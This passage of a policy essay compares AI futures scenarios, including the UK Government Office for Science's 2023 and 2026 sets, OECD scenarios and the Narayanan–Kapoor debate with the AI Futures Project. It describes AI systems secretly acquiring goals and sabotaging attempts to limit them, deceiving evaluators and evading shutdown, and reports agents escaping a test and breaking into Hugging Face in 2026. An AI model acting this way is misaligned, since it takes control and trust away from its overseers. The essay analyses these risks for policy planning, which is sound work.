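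The delay in Plan A is moderate only by comparison with *AI 2027*. Economic growth still roughly doubles every year, and just 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 even if progress was rapid. Plan A would be of little use to an official preparing for moderate progress.

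*AI 2027* warned that its slowdown ending was not a recommendation. The group published some policy advice in 2025, but officials did not get a programme as detailed as the story until the plan came out, 15 months after the scenario. Until then, readers alarmed by the first scenario could choose their own response, including a faster race with China. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

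Semafor reported that people who favour faster AI development dismissed the scenario's assumption that superintelligence would destroy humanity. The newsletter Faster, Please! argued that if one key premise of a scenario is plainly absurd, readers can reasonably treat the whole thing as absurd. This is too harsh a test, since a scenario with one unlikely step may still contain others worth preparing for. But it fairly describes how busy readers behave, and it suggests that every extra detail gives a sceptic another reason to stop reading.

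### Whether changing dates cost the authors credibility

Newspapers mocked AI 2027's authors in January 2026 for changing their forecast. None of the story's dates for superhuman AI had passed by then. AI 2027 had missed targets for 2025, such as the SWE-bench score, but few people outside the field had heard of them. Forecasters are supposed to change their estimates when the evidence changes, but a reader who remembers only "2027" will think the prediction failed.

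The January articles are evidence of some damage, though less than their number suggests, because Antena 3 and tportal both retold a Guardian article. Even Qubit, in a mocking piece, acknowledged that Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had mostly come true. There is little sign that his group lost access to politicians or the press. Axios gave the 2040 plan advance coverage, and a member of the group testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. By November, Croxton (2026) was telling readers of a trade publication for government staff, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

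Invitations can overstate credibility, however. Senators are likely to invite forecasters they already take seriously, and invitations would not show whether other officials stopped listening in January. A survey of how much congressional staff trusted the group before and after the January headlines would have been much better evidence. The group has also put more of its credibility at risk by returning to 2027. If that year ends without anything like superintelligence, the group will have missed the date it is best known for, and this time it will have called that date likely.

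### "Superintelligence" in official language

By autumn 2026 the word "superintelligence" had entered the titles of government initiatives. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Despite its extreme title, the accord is voluntary and consists of ordinary corporate governance measures: internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

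Four days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which Axios covered in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). A diplomat could therefore get quite different ideas of the agenda from the two governments' texts. The talks resemble what Beall had proposed 15 months before and what the 2040 plan needs as a first step, but this doesn't show that either one led to the talks.

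It is hard to measure how far the word "superintelligence" has spread among legislators. The January 2026 search of congressional statements counted members, not uses of a term, at a single moment, so it can't show whether the word became more common after April 2025. A yearly count of the word in the records of Congress and the British Parliament, relative to the number of AI-related speeches, would be simple to make.

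### Other explanations for the change

Politicians were already discussing superintelligence in 2023, so *AI 2027* did not introduce them to the idea. Company leaders had also been promoting it. By the time the scenario appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI was aiming for superintelligence. Officials could have picked up the term from any of them, and these companies have far more lobbyists than the small non-profit behind the scenario.

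The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 probably did more than any text to make loss of control seem real, but some of the change among policymakers came earlier. The discussion at a House roundtable that April turned to existential fears, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*. Representative John McGuire worried that an AI might decide lethal force was immoral and refuse to let American forces use it. In early July, days before the attack, an Axios report on the 2040 plan described the Trump administration as having just come around to the idea of AI safety.

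More capable models are the most likely cause of that earlier change, since officials were using them and the companies were publishing warnings about them. Campaigners were also gaining direct access to policymakers. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported plans for a bipartisan briefing on 16 September, with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra as speakers. Capabilities, incidents and lobbying were by then all drawing attention to AI's dangers, and it would be very difficult to separate their effects from any effect of AI 2027, published the previous year.

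The scenario may still have affected how officials understood these events. Those who had read about Agent-4 in 2025 already had an explanation in mind when real agents escaped a test, while others might have seen only another hacking case. Researchers could look for this effect by asking congressional staff to describe the Hugging Face attack in their own words and comparing the answers of those who had and had not read *AI 2027*. They would also need to know how worried each person had been before reading it.

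## Scenario sets written for governments

Several public bodies have written a range of scenarios, which Kokotajlo's team did not have time to do. Officials with five contrasting scenarios, for example, can look for plans that would work in all of them, so they depend less on any one scenario being right. Britain has published two such sets, with enough detail to show how its officials chose the scenarios and how their idea of an extreme one changed within three years.

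### From 32 combinations to five stories

The Government Office for Science drafted its first set quickly in 2023, for the AI summit at Bletchley Park that November. Over 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed. The work went roughly as follows:

1. *Choose the critical uncertainties.* Staff and experts listed 27 things that matter to the future of AI and are hard to predict. They grouped these into five: what AI can do, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.
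2. *Set the ends of each axis.* They described two contrasting outcomes for each uncertainty. At one end of the safety axis, safeguards keep pace with AI. At the other, companies deploy systems before anyone has fully tested them.
3. *Combine the outcomes.* Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵, or 32, combinations.
4. *Remove the incoherent combinations.* They compared each outcome with every outcome on the other axes. Experts thought that unsafe AI fitted best with low use, for example, because people would not trust it. This left 13 combinations.
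5. *Vote.* Experts picked five that were diverse and interesting enough to be useful.
6. *Write the narratives.* The team put back the detail that the two-ended axes had left out, gave each scenario scores from 1 to 5, and added turning points and questions for policymakers.

Removing combinations saves a lot of work, but it can also remove a future that later seems important. Ruling out one pair of outcomes, such as unsafe AI and heavy use, eliminates eight of the 32 combinations. None of the five scenarios the experts chose in 2023 had that pair, but the most extreme scenario of 2026 does, because governments and companies in an arms race rush to use a system they don't understand.

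The office also deliberately left out largely favourable futures. It assumed that the British government introduced no new policies, so that officials could test their own against the scenarios, and most of the experts thought AI's risks would need government action.

This choice may have affected how people saw the future. In workshops, 32 members of the public found risks easier to imagine than benefits. The office attributes this partly to the scenarios' focus on risk, although participants had expressed more concern than excitement before seeing the scenarios. Participants found one of the most alarming scenarios largely plausible. In it, anyone can download powerful AI agents by the late 2020s, and terrorists use them to develop biological weapons. Some felt it was already starting to happen.

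### The five futures of 2026

For the edition of June 2026, the Government Office for Science separated job losses from adoption, which made six uncertainties. It grouped its five scenarios into three trajectories, according to how fast AI improves:

- *Progress slows.* AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Slow Burn, firms adopt AI about as gradually as they once adopted electricity, and job losses mostly affect junior staff. In Open Frontier, free models come close to the best commercial ones, which helps small businesses but also makes serious cyberattacks frequent.
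- *Progress continues.* AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, the economy booms and people still supervise most of the work. In Transformation Economy, firms replace much of their office staff, and unemployment reaches the level of a recession.
- *Progress takes off.* AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In Take-Off, the leading American system has secretly acquired goals of its own and has significant control over critical infrastructure.

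The scores show how the scenarios differ. A high score for job losses means AI replaces more workers, while a high score for security means AI is safer.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
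| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AI is equally capable in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, but its economic effects differ sharply. In Augmented Growth, most firms use AI to produce more, and real wages rise. In Transformation Economy, only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs. Consumers then spend less, which cancels nearly all the growth AI would otherwise have brought, and much of the profit goes to companies abroad.

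Take-Off has a lot in common with *AI 2027*. Both include a leaked memo, a system that hides its goals while sabotaging attempts to limit it, and decision-makers who dismiss the danger because a rival is close behind. British officials may not have borrowed the plot, since their 2023 scenarios already raised the possibility of an AI that behaves well only because it knows someone is evaluating it. Take-Off also has a more restrained ending, in which humanity still exists in 2030 and an existential threat appears only in the outlook to 2040, as the most extreme possibility. That outlook also includes abundance, though it goes overwhelmingly to the owners of computing infrastructure, energy and capital.

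### What moved from extreme to ordinary

Several things that only the most capable AI could do in the 2023 edition appear in the slow scenarios of 2026, or had already happened by then:

| Development | 2023 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that plan and carry out long tasks | A breakthrough of the late 2020s (capability 5) | Already in use |
| AI that can handle tasks lasting days | A sign of an AGI-like system (capability 5) | Normal in fields such as software (capability 1) |
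| AI that takes computing resources without permission | A side effect of very advanced agents (capability 5) | An occasional event in Open Frontier (capability 1) |
| AI that deceives its evaluators | A worry that nobody can settle (capability 5) | A fact in Take-Off (capability 5) |

The match is not exact. The 2023 text, for instance, refers to a system that works on one task for days, while the 2026 text refers to tasks that would take a person days but that AI might finish in an hour. But the direction is clear. In Open Frontier, rogue systems coordinate huge numbers of copies, gather resources and evade attempts to shut them down. The office published this as part of a slowdown scenario. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They did much less than the systems in Open Frontier, but readers could no longer assume that AI would have to become far more advanced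 before it escaped a test.

Events also overtook the slowest 2023 scenario, AI Disappoints, in which systems in 2030 still struggle with complex reasoning and usually need close supervision. The office replaced it with Slow Burn, explaining that AI was unlikely to "conclusively disappoint". The 2023 set did not come out until April 2025, so its slowest scenario was probably nearly out of date by the time most officials could read it.

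The 2023 and 2026 editions use different scales for capability, so the lower scores in 2026 don't mean that officials had become less concerned about rapid progress. In 2023, two of the five scenarios had the top score, and the average was 3.6. In 2026 only one did, and the average was 2.6.

The office's language about existential risk changed too. In the 2023 edition, it noted that many experts considered such risks very unlikely, with few plausible ways they could happen. In 2026, one of its key findings is that AI could cause serious and "potentially even existential harms" unless governments intervene.

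### Why the office gives no odds

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios because it sees scenarios as a tool for situations where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. It argues that calculating probabilities cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. A figure such as 17% would appear far more precise than the evidence justifies.

There are also technical reasons to leave probabilities out. The five scenarios overlap, and the real future could combine several of them or move from one to another, so it is unclear what a 20% chance of Open Frontier would mean. All five also assume that the British government introduces no new policies, so any probability would describe a future that the office called implausible in 2023.

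However, readers who get no probabilities may assume bad ones. If they treat the five scenarios of 2026 as equally likely, they give a 40% chance to slower progress, 40% to continued progress and 20% to a take-off. These figures depend only on how many scenarios the office wrote for each trajectory. Readers who did the same with the 2023 set would give the most capable AI a 40% chance, although the experts had voted for diverse and interesting scenarios rather than the most likely ones. Other readers may focus on Take-Off, the most frightening of the five 2026 scenarios, and forget the rest.

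Officials can do without probabilities only when a plan performs about the same in every scenario. A scheme to train thousands of junior programmers looks doubtful in all five, because AI writes nearly all code even in the slowest. But suppose that preparing for mass unemployment costs £1 billion and prevents £10 billion of damage in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, but achieves nothing in the other three. It is then worth doing if those two scenarios together have more than a 10% chance, so officials need to judge only whether the probability is above that threshold.

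The office's first edition listed measures that would help in every scenario: reducing bias, teaching people to use AI, and cooperating with other countries. The list is useful, but nearly everyone already supports these aims. The difficult decisions concern measures that are expensive and help in only some scenarios.

The office also has to judge likelihood when it decides which futures are plausible enough to include. It dropped AI Disappoints because it thought that outcome unlikely. It also lists findings that hold across its scenarios, such as that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". It warns readers not to treat these findings as predictions, but most will probably assume that something that happens in all five futures is nearly certain.

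On balance, the office was right not to put probabilities on five overlapping stories. But its three trajectories don't overlap and they cover most of the range, so it could have asked its experts how likely each one was, as the LEAP survey did for its own three scenarios. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a guide for decision-makers, offers a possible compromise. It covers the next 36 months, weighs three projections of how fast AI will progress, and comes with a running assessment of them that experts review. This can show which way the evidence is moving without giving exact odds.

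### Other institutions' futures

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. Each has several variations. The first two are moderate in pace and the last is rapid. Progress Continues is harder to classify, because in the British scenarios AI matches most people at most tasks if current trends simply continue.

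By the same standard, the British set of 2023 had three moderate scenarios and two rapid ones. The 2026 set has two moderate scenarios, one rapid one and two near the boundary. It has nothing like Progress Stalls, which is close to the option that Yarrow found missing from the LEAP survey. An official who used only that set would not have to consider how a plan would fare if AI hardly improved.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each. The ten futures range from an AI winter, in which investment dries up, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. At least two of the five scenarios, Plateau and Big AI, are moderate in pace, since AI either remains narrow or still needs human oversight.

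The two endings of Plateau depend on the result of an enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, AI shares crash, but people have time to adapt and AI becomes an ordinary, useful tool. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and researchers find a way to remove its safeguards. Hackers then overwhelm shops, logistics networks and local governments. AI does not surpass people overall in either ending, so Plateau is a rare published account of severe harm from moderate progress. The harm falls short of catastrophe because governments and companies eventually improve their defences.

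The Centre for Future Generations' moderate scenarios are moderate only in pace. The think tank considers a future without disruption unlikely and says there is no "business-as-usual scenario". Like the British office, it used morphological analysis and groups of experts, and it does not present its scenarios as predictions.

These sets are not independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The OECD paper contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. If that report treats everything from a stall to an acceleration as possible by 2030, its judgement partly repeats the OECD's. The outside experts whom the British office thanks for reviewing or advising on its 2026 set include Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's first author, and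 Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in how governments picture the future of AI.

### Whether officials use the scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which published the scenarios, says departments have used its first set widely and still ask for it regularly, but it gives no figures and lists no decisions that the scenarios affected. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) repeated the new set's stated purpose, which is evidence of publicity but not of use. Thirteen departments and other government bodies took part in workshops for the 2026 edition. The workshops may have changed how some officials think, but officials who helped write the scenarios did not necessarily test policies against them.

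The one detailed example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care. Its staff interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry about whether the scenarios were credible and what they would mean for patients and workers. The staff then analyzed the transcripts and revised the scenarios. Two members of the department describe the method carefully but don't name any policy that failed the test or that the department changed as a result.

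The department used only three of the five scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It treated highly capable AI as a given, reasoning that the important question for health care was how Britain would use it. It also extended each scenario further into the future to create more extreme conditions. Leaving out Slow Burn and Open Frontier in effect gave them no weight, although the office had never called them less likely.

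The choice is understandable, because highly capable AI raises the hardest questions and staff time is limited. But a plan that works with very capable AI can still fail with less capable AI. A hospital plan might, for example, rely on AI to save thousands of hours of staff time. In Slow Burn, public opposition and legal worries keep AI out of parts of health care, so those savings might never come. The department's exercise would not have revealed this. A balanced set of scenarios therefore doesn't guarantee balanced attention, because its users can still pick the more extreme ones.

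Research on other subjects suggests that scenarios change experts' judgements, though not always for the better. In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (2015), Phadnis and colleagues studied specialists in freight transport. The specialists tended to favour an investment more after working through a scenario in which it was useful, and less after one in which it was not. Using several scenarios did not reliably make them less confident, but it shifted them towards more flexible options. This supports giving officials several scenarios instead of one vivid story, because a single scenario seems to make people favour the choices that suit it.

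Detailed scenarios can lead people to overestimate how likely events are. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that when he asked experts to consider detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, many raised their estimates for so many scenarios that the probabilities added up to more than 100%. A hypothetical expert might give Canada a 20% chance of breaking up, then give three separate routes to a break-up 15% each, or 45% in total. An official who reads several stories about superhuman AI could overestimate its likelihood in the same way.

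Neither study was about AI, and freight specialists and political experts may respond differently from civil servants. A department could check the effect on its own staff at little cost. Before a workshop, it could ask participants how likely they think each trajectory is and which of their plans they would change. A month later, it could ask them the same questions again, along with colleagues who had not attended.

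## Which scenarios policy should give most weight to

A government that has written five scenarios must still decide how much of its budget to spend preparing for each. Two groups have disagreed about this since April 2025. Arvind Narayanan, who gave up the distraction argument, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student at Princeton, set out the moderate view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, replied with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

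The disagreement over which scenarios policy should prioritize is about more than their likelihood. A planner also needs to know how much people would lose in each scenario, how much of that loss preparation could prevent, and what the preparation would cost if the scenario never happened.

### The case for moderate scenarios

Moderate scenarios account for much of the probability. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of slow or moderate progress by 2030 at about three quarters. Narayanan and Kapoor offer no percentages, but they describe gradual change as the median outcome. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. Inventing a method, building a product with it and getting people to change how they work all take time. Factories gained little from electricity for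 nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

This is a claim about AI's effects, so it could hold even if capabilities grow quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor stress this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they tell readers not to join their side just because a new model disappoints. The institute's definition of rapid progress covers only what AI can do, so 2030 could meet it even if most offices and hospitals still worked much as they do now.

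The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users will set the pace even if institutions are cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says most of this use began without a decision by hospitals. The users who matter most in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and little prevents an AI company from using its own latest model.

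Both sides have a point, because different harms spread in different ways. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. So while slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual job losses, it is a poor reason to expect cyberattacks to increase gradually too.

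Moderate scenarios also involve problems that governments already know how to tackle. Ali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* compares the companies that dominate AI's supply of computing power with the railroads that once carried 90% of America's coal. States and Congress responded by regulating the railroads' pricing. Regulators could now require cloud companies to treat all customers equally, or break them up if necessary. O'Shaughnessy made an early version of this argument in 2023, pointing out that disputes over a language model's values continue older disputes over social media feeds. Voters can also see who has lost a job, which makes it easier for legislators to defend spending on the problem.

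However, problems that voters understand may get attention without a planner's help, so an extra official might achieve more on a danger that few people are working on. Each side believes the other has more researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI safety researchers concentrate on harmful capabilities and neglect questions such as how criminals actually use AI. The AI Futures Project says that at major AI conferences, papers on concerns like bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) by at least ten to one. Both could be right, since one claim is about safety research and the other is about all AI research.

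Familiar problems can also go unsolved. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they have not yet seen concrete federal action, even on measures both camps support.

### Whether planning for the extreme concentrates power

Preparing for superintelligence could make other dangers worse. If one uncontrollable system could kill everyone, it makes sense to let only a few organizations build powerful AI and to watch them closely. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation. It includes export controls on chips, licences to build advanced models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

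If AI turns out to be a normal technology, those policies will mainly have protected a few companies from competition. A flaw in one company's model will affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, or better able to absorb shocks and recover. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, they recommend better spam filters and staff training, because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketer or a thief will send it.

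They also doubt that governments could enforce nonproliferation. Even though enriched uranium is hard to obtain, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors and sometimes military force. The techniques for building AI are widely known, and their later essay says that rivals can match the leading models within months. A government determined to stay ahead would have to keep adding restrictions, perhaps even on where researchers may travel. They cite encryption software, which the American government once restricted for fear that criminals would use it. Courts and later administrations removed those restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

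O'Shaughnessy worried that if officials treat AI as a security emergency, they will make decisions about it in places like the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have little or no voice. He also thought that belief in imminent superintelligence could lead the United States to impose harsher restrictions on China than the benefits would justify.

The AI Futures Project calls part of this argument a straw man. It doesn't want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone, and it expects the companies' own systems to become dangerous first. If America and China both agreed to slow down, the rules would apply to the most powerful companies, which could reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control of AI. It also doubts that spreading AI widely makes a society more adaptable. For example, a government that suddenly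 needs to cut off terrorists' money could do so more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

The objection is strong against a licence that only the biggest companies can afford, but much weaker against a rule that applies only to those companies. However, an agreement between America and China would need inspectors with unusual powers over private research. The project's answer therefore reduces companies' power partly by giving governments more, which Narayanan and Kapoor also fear.

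### The case for rapid-progress scenarios

Rapid-progress scenarios should get more weight than their probability alone would suggest, mainly because nobody could correct a policy after human extinction, or after an AI system had taken control of the armed forces. By contrast, a government that has prepared badly for unemployment can raise benefits the following year. The AI Futures Project adds that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence being possible, because machines only as capable as the most brilliant people would still be a serious threat if they worked many times faster and companies could copy them at will.

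Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give an AI system such power before it had proved itself on less important work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its developers would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. An AI that behaved well only until it gained power would pass these early tests, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They see deception as an engineering problem and think better AI will also help detect it.

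In their guide they go further and say that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 counts against that confidence. But it does not fully test their position, which relies on many layers of defence outside the AI company as well as inside it.

Supporters of the rapid-progress case also argue that preparation must begin early. The AI Futures Project lists problems that earlier action would have made easier, including antibiotic resistance, expensive housing and the decades it takes to build nuclear power stations. It argues that some preparation would be worthwhile even if the crisis were 50 years away, since today's children would live through it.

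Acting early would have helped in all these cases. Narayanan and Kapoor instead draw a comparison with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about how an industrial society might work but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Rules written too soon can also lock in the wrong categories. For example, a law that treats everything in insurance as high-risk covers a program that reads scanned forms as well as one that decides claims.

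How early a government should start depends on the measure. It may need years to hire people who can test AI models, and those people will be useful however fast AI progresses. Detailed rules for AI systems that nobody has built are much more likely to be wasted.

The third argument is that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. This is a good reason to expect more capable systems soon, but it does little to settle the dispute, because both camps expected high scores. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), three of whom co-wrote AI 2027, thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might outscore the best humans on nearly every benchmark then in use. They also said they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A better sign would be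 whether companies trust AI with work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

An argument that relies on probabilities needs a basis for estimating them. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are neither past cases nor an exact model for AI catastrophe, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They think governments should not use these estimates in cost-benefit calculations.

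They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. By contrast, they say, no amount of observation is likely to settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next ten years.

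The AI Futures Project responds that estimates of nuclear war are not much better grounded. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed by a factor of ten. Nobody has an exact model of how AI might erode trust in society either, yet Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to take that harm seriously.

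The project's main example is COVID-19. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extrapolated from the virus's rapid spread in Wuhan, from "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly. The growthers were right. Their case shows that waiting for certainty can be harmful, although it doesn't show that people who extrapolate are usually right, and the project itself mentions the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910.

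The AI Futures Project has the better argument logically, because doubt about a number is no reason to treat it as zero. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such numbers can't settle a close decision. Waiting for better evidence seems sensible in a case like the asteroid, where astronomers knew exactly what to measure and had seven years before the possible impact. With AI, researchers disagree about what to measure, and the evidence could arrive at the same time as the disaster.

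### When small probabilities take over

Some people reject arguments from extreme outcomes because a large enough loss can justify anything. Philosophers illustrate this with Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however low he puts the probability, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

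The same can happen with extinction. Suppose a project has a one in ten billion chance of preventing it, and ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) more people could live if humanity survives. The project then saves a million lives on average, so a government that followed the calculation might close hospitals to pay for something that will almost certainly achieve nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some people count every possible future life, including simulated ones, and that calculations with infinite values tend to produce absurd results.

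The objection is much weaker when the probability is 10% or 20%, because giving the scenario weight then doesn't require counting future generations or imagining infinite losses. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely, without feeling tricked.

The forecasts of 10% to 20% were for rapid progress, which could turn out well. If rapid progress has a 20% chance, and 5% of rapid futures end in catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe from rapid progress is 1%. No regulator would let an airliner take off with a 1% chance of crashing, and a 1% risk of catastrophe is far too high to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging.

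The size of the risk is also different from the chance that a particular policy will prevent it. A small research grant might lower a 1% risk by one part in a million. Anyone who defends the grant by citing the number of lives at stake is again relying on a tiny chance of a huge benefit, as in Pascal's wager. A treaty between the main AI powers might lower the risk by a tenth, so its supporters would not need to rely on such a small chance.

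### A worked example

The simple calculation below combines probability, losses and the effect of preparation. Its probabilities match the expert panel's first results, although those were really predicted shares of a vote. The other inputs are invented for illustration. Losses are in arbitrary units, and the government has one budget, which it can spend on preparing for one scenario.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
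|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Loss if the scenario happens | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Expected loss (probability × loss) | 0.28 | 2.45 | 11.5 |
| Share of the loss that the budget prevents | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Expected gain from spending the budget | 0.056 | 0.49 | 0.23 |

The rapid scenario accounts for about 81% of the total expected loss, but the budget does more than twice as much good in the moderate one. This is because governments in this example know how to help workers who have lost their jobs but have little idea how to control a superintelligent machine.

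The order reverses if the budget can prevent more than about 4.3% of the loss in the rapid scenario (0.49 ÷ 11.5). Nobody can currently tell whether a safety programme would prevent 2% or 5% of that loss, so the calculation can't show which scenario deserves the money. But it does show that tractability, or how much of a problem extra effort can solve, matters as much as probability and stakes. People who argue for the rapid scenario only because it would be terrible, or for the moderate one only because it is more likely, leave out two of these three factors.

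With these numbers, the loss in the rapid scenario is ten times the loss in the moderate one, but the budget is a tenth as effective. These differences cancel out, so the choice between the scenarios depends only on which is more probable.

The loss of 50 could be an average in which 19 out of 20 rapid futures cause no loss and one causes a loss of 1,000. If the worst case were a loss of 5,000 instead, the average would be 250, and spending on the rapid scenario would gain 1.15, more than twice as much as spending on the moderate one. People who disagree only about how bad extinction would be can therefore want opposite policies.

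Real governments can split a budget between scenarios, and the first money spent on each usually achieves the most. Suppose half the budget achieves three quarters of what the full budget would, preventing 15% of the loss in the moderate scenario or 1.5% in the rapid one. An equal split would then gain 0.37 + 0.17, or 0.54, more than spending the whole budget on either scenario.

A commenter on *AI 2040* applied similar reasoning to the whole problem. They thought there was too little political will to restrict AI research, and wanted to focus on the unlikely futures in which enough suddenly appears, because a good plan could succeed there. This can be sensible, since effort spent on futures where no plan works is wasted. But it gives planners a reason to assume whatever lucky events their plan needs, so they should also estimate how likely those events are.

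### Measures that help in several scenarios

The worked example assumes that spending on one scenario does nothing for the others. If a measure helps in all three, its gains add up. In the example, such a measure would match the best specialized measure if it were only about 63% as effective in each scenario as the measure designed for that scenario.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to look for measures that should help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. These include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, technical experts in government and legal protection for whistleblowers. In a rapid-progress scenario, officials could learn from incident reports that AI agents had begun to escape from tests. In a moderate one, they could learn of a new type of fraud or a medical program that keeps missing the same disease.

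The joint statement shows how far this agreement extends. It grew out of a workshop in July 2025, at which participants from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed to find any. Kapoor and colleagues agree on 11 points. Several have direct consequences for policy:

- AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making.
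- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test their systems during and after training.
- Governments should build up enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- Governments should watch for an intelligence explosion that a company keeps secret.

Both camps could support the last point, though for different reasons. AI 2027 predicts an intelligence explosion, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to prevent one. But both camps think rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous if it happened.

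They also agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, only faster and cheaper. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the results would not be normal if companies developed and deployed such a system within ten years. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether that will happen, and much less about its effects.

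On some policies, policymakers still have to choose which scenario to give more weight. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that releasing open models would help if AI is a normal technology, because more people could use them for defence, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously, ready to change course. The AI Futures Project would judge such trade-offs in light of the possibility that AI is the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced. It describes Narayanan and Kapoor's side as about 75% allies and 25% opponents.

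Measures that help in every scenario can also be hard to carry out. Defending schools, hospitals and power grids against AI-assisted hackers requires funding from legislators and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. Narayanan and Kapoor think this difference helps explain why drastic action looks attractive, even to people who might get better results from ordinary government.

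### Policies sorted by scenario

A government can also decide in advance which policies belong to which future. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sorts nine ideas from economists and policy experts in this way:

| Scenario | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Nearly all scenarios | Grants for training at work; tax breaks for retraining; closing corporate tax loopholes; faster permits for data centers and power lines |
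| Moderate: measurable wage cuts and job losses | Support for workers displaced by AI; taxes on computing power or on AI's output |
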